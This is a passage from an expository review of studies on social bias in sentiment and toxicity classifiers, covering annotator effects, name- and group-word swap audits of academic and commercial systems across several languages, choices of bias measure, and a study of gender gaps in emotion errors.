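The labels were the same each time, apart from words missing from some sets of vectors, so the change in bias must come from the vectors. Vectors trained on news text were no less biased than those trained on the open web. Numberbatch, Speer's own project, includes a step that removes some ethnic and gender associations. It reduced the bias without lowering accuracy, but the groups still differed (p = 0.01).

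ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) recounts some readers' objection that nobody does serious language processing this way. They are right that current classifiers do not average single words, but most still learn sentiment on top of representations from pretraining, so bias can still enter there. The experiment does not show how much of the bias in such a classifier comes from pretraining, because training on thousands of labelled sentences about real people could strengthen or weaken the associations.

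### Same texts, different annotators

A researcher can isolate the annotators' effect by reversing Speer's design and changing only the labels. Two groups of people label the same texts, and the researcher trains several models on each group's labels, because training involves some chance. All the models have the same pretrained starting point, training procedure and number of labels per text, so hostile texts and pretraining affect both groups' models equally. To estimate how large a difference to expect from chance alone, the researcher can also train models on labels from random halves of the annotators. The most direct test is to compare the models' scores for the same sentences, especially sentences that differ only in a name.

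Researchers have also tried removing the texts that mention a group, using tweets about age and texts about politicians. This is a weaker test of the annotators' influence because it removes both the shift they introduced into the labels and any hostility in the texts themselves.

Few datasets allow the stronger test. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that most datasets of political images either publish one aggregated label or discard the individual annotators' records. The experiments that follow come from related tasks, mostly abuse detection, and none of them trained a sentiment classifier.

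In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used Wikipedia discussion comments that about ten people each had rated for toxicity. They trained ten simple classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mix. On test comments labelled by women, the men's classifiers found 42% of the toxic comments and the women's found 43%. On test comments labelled by men, the figures were 46% and 47%. Changing who labelled the test data therefore changed the share of toxic comments found by four percentage points, compared with one point for changing who labelled the training data.

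The lower figures on women's labels mean that the classifiers missed more of the comments that women found toxic. Binns and colleagues interpret them as more false alarms, but false alarms were about equally common for both sexes. The women's test labels were probably also noisier. Fewer women had rated each comment, and the researchers drew ten ratings per sex with replacement, so the same few women's ratings were often counted several times.

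Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh improved on this in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (2020), using labels for personal attacks from the same Wikipedia project. They kept only comments that at least six people from each group had labelled, and trained 20 DistilBERT classifiers per group. Classifiers trained on men's and women's labels did not differ significantly (p = 0.83), but those trained on labels from people of different ages, education levels and first languages did, with p-values of 0.001 or lower. The table gives their average F1 scores.

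| Who labelled the training comments | Tested on the same group's labels | Tested on the other group's labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.768 | 0.764 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.839 |

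Models trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels better (0.818) than models trained on the non-native speakers' own labels did (0.786). Models trained on labels from over-30s or less educated annotators also did better on both groups' labels than their counterparts. If each model had simply learned its own group's idea of an attack, it should have predicted that group's labels better than the rival model did. The labels clearly changed the models, but the pattern seems to reflect how useful each group's labels were for training more than different ideas of what counts as an attack. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that native speakers recognise attacks that others miss, which would fit these results.

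The 20 classifiers for each group learned from the same comments and drew on the same pool of annotators. The tiny p-values are therefore evidence that the gap persists when training is repeated, but not that a new set of over-30s would produce the same gap.

Demographic groups might be the wrong groups to compare. In *Investigating Annotator Bias with a Graph-Based Approach*, Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh (2020) grouped the Wikipedia annotators by how they labelled rather than by background. They linked annotators who had rated the same comments, weighted each link by how well the two agreed, and used an algorithm to find clusters. They then trained a classifier on each large cluster's labels. The classifiers' F1 scores differed by less than 1.5 points on a shared test set with everyone's labels, but scores fell by as much as 12 points when the test labels came from a single cluster.

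The three-part label explains much of this contrast. Each comment had about ten labels, so a cluster's majority often rested on only a few people. Training averages out the noise in their labels over thousands of comments, but in a test each noisy label can count as an error. The small differences on the shared test set don't prove that the models were alike. Two classifiers can have the same F1 score and make different mistakes, and a shift that affects only comments about one group would barely change an average over all comments.

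In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave the same 25,500 news comments to three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither group. Every comment got five ratings from each pool.

The pools' overall ratings were almost the same, but for about 12% of comments, a minority pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the pools' averages were equal. This pattern is consistent with a shift tied to certain names or topics, which an overall average would not show.

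Goyal and colleagues then trained a model on each pool's ratings. One comment supported the LGBT cause and objected to calling gay marriage a sin. The control pool's model gave it a toxicity score of 0.52, and the LGBTQ pool's model gave it 0.12. Another comment, which quoted homicide statistics for Black and white Americans, scored 0.18 with the control model and 0.39 with the African American pool's model. The researchers also tested whether each model could distinguish harmless sentences containing a group word from toxic sentences without it. The LGBTQ pool's model did better than the control model on "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim", and slightly better on "gay". The African American pool's model did better than the control model on "Muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer".

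Of the experiments on text, this one comes closest to showing annotators' views attached to group words inside a model. But the researchers trained only one model per pool and picked the example comments because their scores differed most, so chance may account for part of the gaps. The models' ranking also changed between test sets. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech, the LGBTQ pool's model ranked a toxic text above a harmless one 79% of the time, against 75% for the control model and 71% for the African American pool's model. On ordinary news comments the order reversed, with 87% for the LGBTQ pool's model, 90% for the control model and 91% for the African American pool's model.

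Annotators' political opinions can also carry over to models. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of supportive speech in comments on LGBTQ+ news, trained separate models on the labels of Republicans, Democrats and Independents. Partisan differences remained in the models, although the models agreed with one another more than the human groups did, as one would expect if training averages out individual noise.

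### A test with an outside yardstick

Nobody can measure a text's sentiment separately from someone's judgement of it. Facial expressions partly avoid this problem, because a smile involves particular muscles and software can detect their movement without deciding whether the person looks happy. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, first checked that their software detected the relevant muscle movements about equally accurately in men and women. They then compared labels for faces with the same muscle movements. In ExpW, a collection of 91,793 faces from the web, annotators had labelled 87% of women with raised cheeks and lip corners as happy, but only 80% of men with the same movements. Two smaller collections of laboratory photographs showed no significant gap.

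A model trained on ExpW learned the difference. On test photographs in which equal shares of men and women were happy, it classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy, a gap of 5.7 points. Chen and Joo then changed labels at random until men and women with the same muscle movements were equally likely to have the label "happy", and retrained the model. The gap fell to 0.5 points.

This is strong evidence that labels can carry a lean into a model, although the researchers edited the labels themselves instead of asking a second group of annotators. They also balanced the second training set so that every combination of gender and muscle movement was equally common, which could have reduced the gap on its own. When they trained the original kind of model five times on smaller samples, the gap averaged 5.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a single before-and-after comparison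 gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

The lean can also pass from one dataset to another. AffectNet, another large collection, contains about 420,000 faces labelled by people and about 540,000 labelled by a model trained on those labels. Among faces without raised lip corners, people labelled 13% of the women and 9% of the men happy, while the model labelled 24% of the women and 16% of the men happy. Among faces with raised lip corners, the gap between women and men was about 8 points in the human labels and 4 in the model's. A developer who trains only on the model-labelled faces would still inherit a lean that began with human annotators.

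## Tests that swap names and group words, in academic and commercial systems

Outsiders rarely have access to the training data they would need to trace a classifier's bias to its labels, but they can run a paired-sentence test on any classifier that lets them submit sentences and read the scores. Researchers and journalists have therefore used the test on hundreds of systems, including paid services whose makers reveal little about how they built them.

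### How the test works

The tester writes a template, a sentence with gaps such as "PERSON made me feel EMOTION", and fills the gaps to make pairs like "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". If a classifier that scores anger from 0 to 1 gives the first sentence 0.62 and the second 0.64, the difference of 0.02 must come from the one word that changed.

A single pair does not show a general lean, because the same classifier might score the man higher when the emotion word is "furious". The tester therefore scores many pairs, always subtracts in the same order, and checks whether the average difference could be chance. The usual check is a paired t-test:

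t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

If the average difference is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.04 and there are 44 pairs, t is about 3.3 and the p-value about 0.002. With 1,584 pairs, t is about 20 and the p-value is practically zero.

Testing many systems requires a stricter significance threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 438 tests of unbiased systems would produce about 22 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0001 here. The result from 44 pairs would then no longer be significant, although the average difference is the same as with 1,584 pairs.

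A significant result means the lean is consistent, but it may still be tiny. With 1,584 pairs and the same standard deviation, an average difference of 0.004 would be significant even at the corrected threshold. The t-test also treats the pairs as independent, although they reuse a few templates and group words. If a classifier scores "my aunt" oddly, it will do so in every template.

### One set of sentences, 219 systems

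Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built a standard set of such sentences, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. It has 60 ways of referring to a person: 40 first names, half typical of African Americans and half of European Americans, and ten pairs of phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother". Seven templates combine each of these with 20 emotion words, making 8,400 sentences. Four neutral templates, such as "I saw PERSON in the market", add another 240, for a total of 8,640.

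The systems came from a 2018 competition in which 50 teams predicted emotions in tweets. The teams submitted 219 sets of predictions for five tasks, scoring tweets from 0 to 1 for valence or for the strength of anger, fear, joy or sadness. They also had to score a second file without being told where it came from, and learned only afterwards that it was a bias test.

For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared each female phrase with its male counterpart, and the average for female names with the average for male names. That gave 1,584 comparisons per system. For race, they compared only the averages for the two groups of names, which gave 144. The table shows how many systems leaned in each direction.

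| Task | Women higher | Men higher | No significant gender lean | African American names higher | European American names higher | No significant racial lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most of the systems consistently scored one gender or race higher, with a significant difference by gender in 76% and by race in 85%. The pattern was clearer for race. Most systems gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with African American names, and higher joy scores and a more positive valence to the same sentences with European American names. For gender, the direction depended on the emotion. Systems more often gave sentences about women higher scores for anger, joy and valence, and sentences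 about men higher scores for fear. They split almost evenly on sadness.

The differences were mostly small. Among systems with a significant lean, the average difference was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale, and the largest for any single pair was 0.34. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) calculate that an average difference of 3% on a five-point rating scale is equivalent to taking one point off 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a group, or changing 3 of every 100 from the best rating to the worst.

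Score differences between racial groups were more common than those between genders but smaller, partly because of the test design. Each racial comparison averages 20 names on each side, so the effects of individual names largely cancel out. Most gender comparisons use a single phrase on each side, so the effects of individual phrases remain.

Systems with no significant gender bias still gave the two sentences in a pair anger scores that differed by about 0.04 on average, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. The difference was about 0.02 for systems that scored sentences about women higher. A classifier can therefore pass this test if gender words shift its scores in inconsistent directions. Most of the systems that passed were also inaccurate on ordinary tweets.

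On the four neutral templates alone, few systems had a significant gender lean (5 of 36 on valence, for example). But these templates provide only 44 comparisons, too few for most leans to reach the corrected significance threshold. The average differences were often slightly larger than on the full set, perhaps because a gender word has more influence when the sentence contains no emotion word.

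### What the competition shows about the source

Kiritchenko and Mohammad entered a simple baseline that learned one weight per word from the competition's labelled tweets. It used no word embeddings, sentiment lexicons or other data, so any bias in it must come from those tweets or their labels.

The baseline had a small gender bias, scoring sentences about men higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences about women higher for valence. Its racial bias was almost zero, with differences that varied by less than 0.002. On every task except joy, this bias also ran in the opposite direction from that of most systems. The baseline scored sentences with European American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with African American names as more positive.

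The labelled tweets are therefore an unlikely source of the racial lean in most of the competing systems. Word embeddings are a better candidate, since they alone produced a strong racial lean in Speer's experiment, but this is not proof, for two reasons. First, a model that learns one weight per word cannot react to a name that never occurs in its training tweets, and names like Lakisha and Shaniqua are probably rare there. A system with embeddings could learn a lean from more common names in the labelled tweets and extend it to the rare ones. Second, the outside resources also contained human judgements, since some teams added other collections of labelled tweets and many used lexicons of words rated by people.

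The baseline's gender bias came from the labelled tweets supplied for training, but it could reflect either the tweets themselves or the annotators' labels. The organisers found the tweets by searching Twitter for emotion words, then had people label them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest the collection method as a possible source, but nobody had a second group of annotators relabel the tweets.

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) later used the same valence tweets to train a different kind of model, the pretrained language model RoBERTa, to classify text as positive or negative. On six of the seven emotional templates, RoBERTa rated sentences about men as significantly more positive, whereas the baseline had favoured women. Since both models learned from the same annotated tweets, the labels alone cannot determine which gender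 a classifier favours.

Researchers still use the corpus. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025), for example, applied it to small open language models. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, sentences containing "displeasing" had an average anger score of 67 when they were about men and 43 when they were about women. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the averages were 28 and 31. For seven of nine anger words, the two larger models gave higher scores to sentences about women, which was also the more common direction in 2018. The models' answers were partly random, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

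According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), researchers often use the corpus to look for "annotation bias" in sentiment and toxicity classifiers. That term is too strong, because the test measures how a finished system reacts to a name. As the 2018 baseline shows, annotators may have had little to do with that reaction.

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM

In 2017 a journalist typed short statements of identity into Google's Cloud Natural Language service, which scores text from −1 to 1. According to Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), the service rated "I'm Christian" positive, "I'm a Sikh" more positive, and "I'm a Jew" slightly negative. It rated statements about being homosexual or a gay black woman negative, and a statement about being a dog neutral. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans*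 (2017) repeated the test and reported scores of 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual".

Google apologised, promised to "correct this specific case" and said it was working to improve its models more generally. Motherboard noted that the service reliably treated first names and genders as neutral, so a test that swapped only names would have missed the problem.

Two years later the three largest services passed a similar test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software with many simple examples, and applied it to Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. All three rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral every time, and a second round in April 2020 gave similar results. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail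 these simple tests", not that they are fair.

By contrast, a BERT model trained on film reviews always rated such sentences negative for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian", and positive for "Asian" and "straight". Like DistilBERT, this model had not learned a neutral label, but that does not explain why it rated sentences negative for some groups and positive for others.

Ribeiro and colleagues also changed single words in real tweets that people had sent to airlines, for example replacing Sharon with Erin or Cuba with Canada. They counted a failure when the classification changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. The table gives the failure rates in percent.

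| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Another location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Another neutral word | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| One typing error | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

These swaps did not compare social groups, but they give a baseline for how much a classifier's output changes when it should not. Google's service changed its output about as often for a new name as for a new neutral word. A different result after swapping Emily for Lakisha in a few tweets may therefore reflect ordinary instability. Evidence of racial bias would be changes in a consistent direction across many names, or larger changes between groups than within them. Swapping locations changed Google's and Amazon's outputs more often than swapping neutral words did, so place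 names may carry some sentiment of their own in those systems.

*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Sentiment Detection using Multiple Black Box Models* (2022) tested sentiment services from Google, Amazon and IBM with sentences that differed only in the genders of a perpetrator and a victim. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores differed by an average of 0.059 for Google, 0.058 for Amazon and 0.055 for IBM, and the gender difference was significant for all three. These averages ignore direction, so inconsistent score changes raise them as much as a consistent bias toward one gender does. The services' typical error against human ratings was about ten times as large, between 0.56 and 0.74.

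All these results are historical. Companies replace the models behind their services, and customers usually cannot query the versions from 2017.

These tests also don't identify the cause of a bias. A score of −0.2 for "I'm gay" could come from the annotators, the texts, automatic labels, a word list or pretraining. Finding the source requires retraining the system with one component replaced, as Speer did with word vectors, but for a commercial system only the company has the components. A neutral score after a complaint is equally hard to interpret, because the company may have retrained the model on better data or only added a rule for a few sentences.

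### Disability

Sentences from real conversations make a harder test than invented ones such as "I am a deaf person". For *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases, such as "a person who is deaf", and scored the results with the 2019 version of Google's sentiment service.

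Phrases that disability organisations recommend lowered the score by 0.04 on average, and phrases they advise against lowered it by 0.06. But "a person without a disability" lowered it by 0.05. Much of the average fall may therefore come from replacing a pronoun with a longer phrase, or from the word "disability" itself. The score fell further for some conditions, by 0.14 for Down's syndrome and by 0.11 for phrases about limited mobility, such as "a wheelchair user". The largest fall, 0.27, was for "an invalid", which is an unkind phrase, so a lower score for it may be partly correct.

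Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a source of the bias in a toxicity dataset of online comments. Comments that mentioned mental illness contained words about homelessness, guns and drugs far more often than other comments did. A model trained on such comments could learn to connect mental illness with unpleasant topics, but there is no evidence that Google trained its sentiment service on them.

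They also had BERT complete sentences about people with and without disabilities, and counted how often Google's service rated its suggested words as negative. The share was 18% for people without a disability, 29% for blind people and 28% for deaf people, but only 9% for people with Down's syndrome. Down's syndrome thus had the fewest negative associations in BERT, although it had the largest fall among the recommended phrases. One pretrained model's associations are a poor predictor of the scores of another company's product, or even of another product from the same company.

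In *Automated Ableism* (2023), Venkit, Srinath and Wilson compared four tools on 1,920 test sentences. They filled ten templates with clinical terms ("hearing loss", "depression"), everyday terms ("deaf", "blind"), terms for people without a disability, and common adjectives ("new", "big"). The table gives the average change in score compared with the same sentences without any such term.

| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Without a disability | Common adjectives |
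|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all four tools are biased against people with disabilities. The evidence is good for three; the exception is Google's service, which lowered its score by 0.04 for clinical terms but by 0.05 for common adjectives. On these sentences, it seems to have reacted to almost any added word.

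VADER and TextBlob both use word lists, which can create a bias that nobody intended. It is reasonable to rate "loss" and "depression" as negative, but VADER then applies the rating for "loss" to "My friend with hearing loss has a butterfly garden". This bias comes from the annotators' ratings, but it does not require the annotators to be prejudiced. In TextBlob, "My neighbour is a tall person" scores 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" scores −0.50.

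DistilBERT's bias was larger in real text. When Venkit and colleagues put the same terms into sentences from Reddit and Twitter, its average score was −0.44 with clinical terms for disability, −0.41 with everyday ones, and −0.12 with terms for people without a disability.

### Gender, religion and nationality in Bengali

Most audits concern English, for which developers have many tools. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) tested all 13 working Bengali sentiment tools they could find on two public software sites in November 2022. Their test set included over 50,000 pairs of sentences that named a gender, a religion (Hindu or Muslim) or a nationality (Bangladeshi or Indian). Other sentences only implied the group through names, words for relatives or regional vocabulary.

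Both sentences in one pair translate as "I talked to elder sister yesterday", but one uses *didi*, the usual word among Bengali Hindus, and the other uses *apa*, the usual word among Bengali Muslims. On a scale from 0 to 1, one tool scored the *didi* sentence 0.00003 and the *apa* sentence 0.99.

Das and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and so does not require them to follow a bell curve. They counted a tool as biased only if it also favoured the same group in at least eight of ten separate portions of the data. Five tools favoured women and four favoured men. Four favoured Hindus and five favoured Muslims. Ten favoured Bangladeshis, two favoured Indians and one favoured neither consistently.

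Das and colleagues interpret these results as a continuation of colonial hierarchies. For gender and religion, the even split better fits the explanation that each tool's bias reflects quirks in its own training data. A shared prejudice would push most tools in the same direction, as happened with nationality. But the nationality result could also arise because Bengali texts mention India in more hostile contexts, and the audit did not examine the training texts.

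The researchers also asked whether tools favour their developers' own group and found no significant link. This is weak evidence, because only seven tools had developers who disclosed their backgrounds. Six of those tools came from Bangladesh, and five of the six favoured Bangladeshis. The only one from India also favoured Bangladeshis.

### Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German

The test sentences can't simply be translated word for word, because German and Spanish adjectives change with gender, and the Japanese word *gaijin* means much the same as "foreigner" but sounds more negative. For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) had native speakers adapt the templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. The researchers then trained classifiers for each language and for English on Amazon reviews, using the star ratings as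 labels.

The classifiers were biased even though no annotators took part. The English classifiers tended to be less biased than those in other languages, although the amount and type of training data were the same. In every language, simple models without pretraining were the most biased, and their gender bias often went against men. Changing a single word sharply changed the output of some of these models. The German one moved sentences from very positive to very negative when a member of a minority replaced an unmarked person. Pretrained models made many smaller changes that partly cancelled out.

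Pretraining thus reduced the bias here, whereas in Speer's experiment it was the only plausible source. The two results are compatible. A simple model trained on long product reviews learns little that applies to a short sentence about a conversation, so an accidental weight on one word can determine the score. Pretraining helps a model interpret the rest of the sentence, although it also adds associations of its own.

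Developers who lack labelled data in a language often train a multilingual model on English reviews and apply it directly to that language. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested how this affects bias by changing one part of the training at a time. They began with a model pretrained in the target language and then trained on labelled reviews in that language. Next they switched to multilingual pretraining but kept the same reviews. Finally they replaced the reviews with English ones.

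The final model was usually more biased than the original, and most of the increase appeared when the pretraining changed. The exceptions were gender in Chinese and immigrants in Spanish, where adding the English reviews caused most of the increase. Adding these reviews also made the training set about ten times larger, so language may not be the only reason. Bias varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, even when accuracy did not. The researchers therefore trained each model five times and combined the results by majority vote.

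Gender leans went in both directions, but on the race and immigrant tests no model leaned against the privileged group on average. The test sentences may explain part of this pattern. In Japanese and German, many pairs compare a person whose group is not mentioned with one whose group is, such as "that person" and "that Korean person". The designers had a good reason for this, since speakers rarely mention that someone belongs to the majority. But the comparison mixes the effect of "Korean" with the effect of mentioning any nationality, much as the disability tests mixed the effect of a condition with that of a longer phrase. Adding "that Japanese person" as a third version would separate the two effects. The Spanish and English tests compare names with names, so they do not have this problem.

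*Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (2022) extended the corpus to Spanish and Arabic and tested combinations of traits, such as gender together with ethnicity. It found significant biases in five emotion models, for both single traits and combinations.

### What a name stands for

The names Shaniqua and Heather suggest different races, but they may also differ in the social class they suggest, when they were popular, and how often they appear in a model's training data. Some names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, such as Frank, Ebony and Jasmine, are also ordinary words. A score difference between names associated with different races shows that names affect the classifier's output, but race may be only part of the reason.

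Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these signals. They had six language models fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names, balancing the pairs to isolate age and gender. Over 300,000 responses, gender had the strongest influence, followed by age, the popularity of the name, and race. The preferences also depended heavily on the sentence. Choosing a name is a different task from scoring sentiment, but the ranking suggests that race may not explain the whole effect of a name.

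How testers pick the names affects the result too. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used 200 names in 211 short biographies to test 19 models. The researchers started with the most frequent names in each of five ethnic groups and kept those whose embeddings lay closest to phrases like "Black American community" and furthest from the other groups. This makes the signal of ethnicity clear, but it favours names that models associate most strongly with a group. The results may therefore overstate the effect for people with less distinctive names, such as a Black person called Michael.

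Group words avoid the ambiguity of names but have ambiguities of their own. "I'm a Jew" and "I'm Christian" differ in grammar as well as religion, because "Jew" is a noun and "Christian" can be read as an adjective. Testers also need to be careful when they swap "old" and "young", or the names of politicians.

### When rewording changes the verdict

Rewording a template without changing its meaning should not change the result. Seshadri and colleagues wrote 40 new versions of the seven emotional templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, changing "The situation makes PERSON feel EMOTION", for example, to "PERSON is feeling EMOTION due to the situation". Specialists checked that each new version was close enough in meaning to the original.

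RoBERTa's result changed category from the original in 13 of the 40 versions. A significant lean towards men disappeared in nine, appeared in three, and reversed to favour women in one. A developer who relied on a single template could therefore judge the same model biased or unbiased depending on the phrasing.

The overall lean was more consistent than this suggests, since 28 of the 29 new versions with a significant result favoured men. A small change in the average difference can also be enough to make a significant result non-significant, so some of the 13 changes may be slight. The experiment gives strong reason not to trust a single template, but weaker reason not to average over many.

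Short templates are also unlike most of what people write. *BTC-SAM* (2025) uses a language model to write more varied test sentences and then produce the swapped versions. One sentence praises a leader who earns "the respect and admiration of his followers", and the swapped version replaces "his" with "her". This quickly produces thousands of sentences, but the model is instructed to write stereotypes, so someone still has to check that a fair classifier should give both versions the same score. The language model's associations may also determine which situations the test covers.

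Even a good set of test sentences can detect only the biases it tests for. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn in *Bias Beyond English* that a system can show no bias on their test and still harm the groups the test covers.

### One set of scores, several measures of bias

Two researchers can run the same sentences through the same classifier and report different amounts of bias if they use different measures. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* reviewed 146 papers and sorted 22 measures into three families, according to what they compare. One family compares every group with every other group. Another compares each group with a reference, such as the majority or the original sentence. The third summarises all the groups at once, for example by the range between the lowest and highest scores.

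Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a 0.60 probability of being positive if it mentions a Christian, 0.60 if it mentions a Jew and 0.45 if it mentions a Muslim. The average difference between pairs of groups is 0.10, the average difference from the Christian score is 0.075, and the range is 0.15. All three figures are correct, but someone who compares 0.075 from one audit with 0.15 from another would conclude that the second classifier is twice as biased, even if both classifiers gave the scores above.

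Measures also differ in whether they use probabilities or final labels. With a cut-off of 0.50, the sentence about a Muslim is labelled negative and the other two positive. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80, the differences between them would be the same, but all three sentences would be labelled positive. In the review, all the measures for swapped sentences used probabilities, while 13 of the 16 that compare groups of texts used final labels. A classifier can therefore look biased in a swapped-sentence test and fair in a comparison of error rates, even for the same group.

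The averages of signed and absolute differences can also diverge. If a name raises the score by 0.2 in half of the sentences and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.2. The signed average matters to a researcher who averages thousands of texts, because the errors cancel, but a person's single complaint can still get the wrong score.

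## Errors that depend on who wrote the text: gender and dialect

Swapping names in test sentences cannot show whether a classifier makes more mistakes on text by some groups of writers than by others, because the tester wrote every sentence. To measure this, researchers need real texts by writers whose group is known, and correct labels to count the mistakes against.

### Why ordinary tests miss these errors

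Suppose 100 women and 100 men each write a post while feeling sad. Annotators recognise the sadness in 80 of the women's posts and 70 of the men's, and label the rest neutral. A developer trains a classifier that reproduces these judgements perfectly, then tests it on similar posts labelled by the same annotators. It scores 100% for both sexes, but it misclassifies what the writers felt in about 20% of the women's posts and 30% of the men's. The test doesn't show this difference because its labels contain the same mistakes.

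Such a test can even give a better classifier a lower score. A classifier that recognised the sadness in 80 of the men's posts would disagree with the annotators about ten of them, so its measured accuracy on men's posts would fall from 100% to 90%. Real classifiers copy their annotators less exactly, so an ordinary test may hide only part of the gap.

Hiring annotators who resemble the writers helps only slightly. Li and colleagues gave each social media post in their study to three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and to three who differed from the writer in at least two of these. On average, the matched annotators found 39% of the emotions that the writers had marked, and the others found 35%. The difference is statistically significant, but both groups missed most of what the writers reported. The TalkLife study avoided this problem by using the writers'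 own mood tags.

### Mood tags from 147,000 writers

Smirnov and colleagues started from two opposite predictions. Classifiers might make more errors on women's texts, because many training datasets contain less material by or about women, or on men's texts, because men tend to express emotions less openly and report more difficulty describing them. The researchers registered their design and significance thresholds in advance.

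They kept 16 of TalkLife's 64 mood tags and grouped them into five emotions, then into positive and negative. The tags, emotions and two polarities made 23 classes. After removing very short and very long posts, they had 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female. They ran 18 models on these posts: three word lists, six trained classifiers and nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. This gave 414 combinations of model and class.

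The researchers counted two kinds of error. A valence error gives a post the opposite sign from the writer's tag, and a salience error labels an emotional post neutral. Suppose a model labels 30 of 90 sad posts negative, 30 neutral and 30 positive. Its valence error is 50%, because 30 of the 60 posts it labeled negative or positive have the wrong sign. Its salience error is also 50%, because 30 of the 60 posts it labeled negative or neutral were labeled neutral. Its total error is 67%, because 60 of the 90 labels are wrong.

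For the word lists and trained classifiers, valence errors were significantly higher for men than for women in all 18 comparisons of positive and negative posts, 43 of 45 comparisons of emotions, and 115 of 144 comparisons of single mood tags. They were never significantly higher for women. All nine language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts, but Smirnov and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they had not preregistered it.

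These counts make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. All the models labelled the same posts, so a peculiarity of those posts would affect every comparison. The significance test also treats the posts as independent, although the average user wrote about 12 of them. Still, word lists, trained classifiers and language models have little in common, so a flaw in one developer's training data is unlikely to explain a gap that appears in all of them.

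A more serious doubt is whether men choose their mood tags more carelessly or more ironically than women do. If so, every classifier will seem to make more mistakes on men's posts, even if it detects men's and women's moods equally well. Li and colleagues found that some writers' labels in their data looked spurious, but kept them because nobody else can check what a writer felt. The same problem applies to TalkLife.

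The result is also limited to English posts from 2011 to early 2019 on a platform for sharing feelings. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran only models they could host themselves, so it is not known whether the largest commercial models have the same gap.

### Do annotators cause the gender gap?

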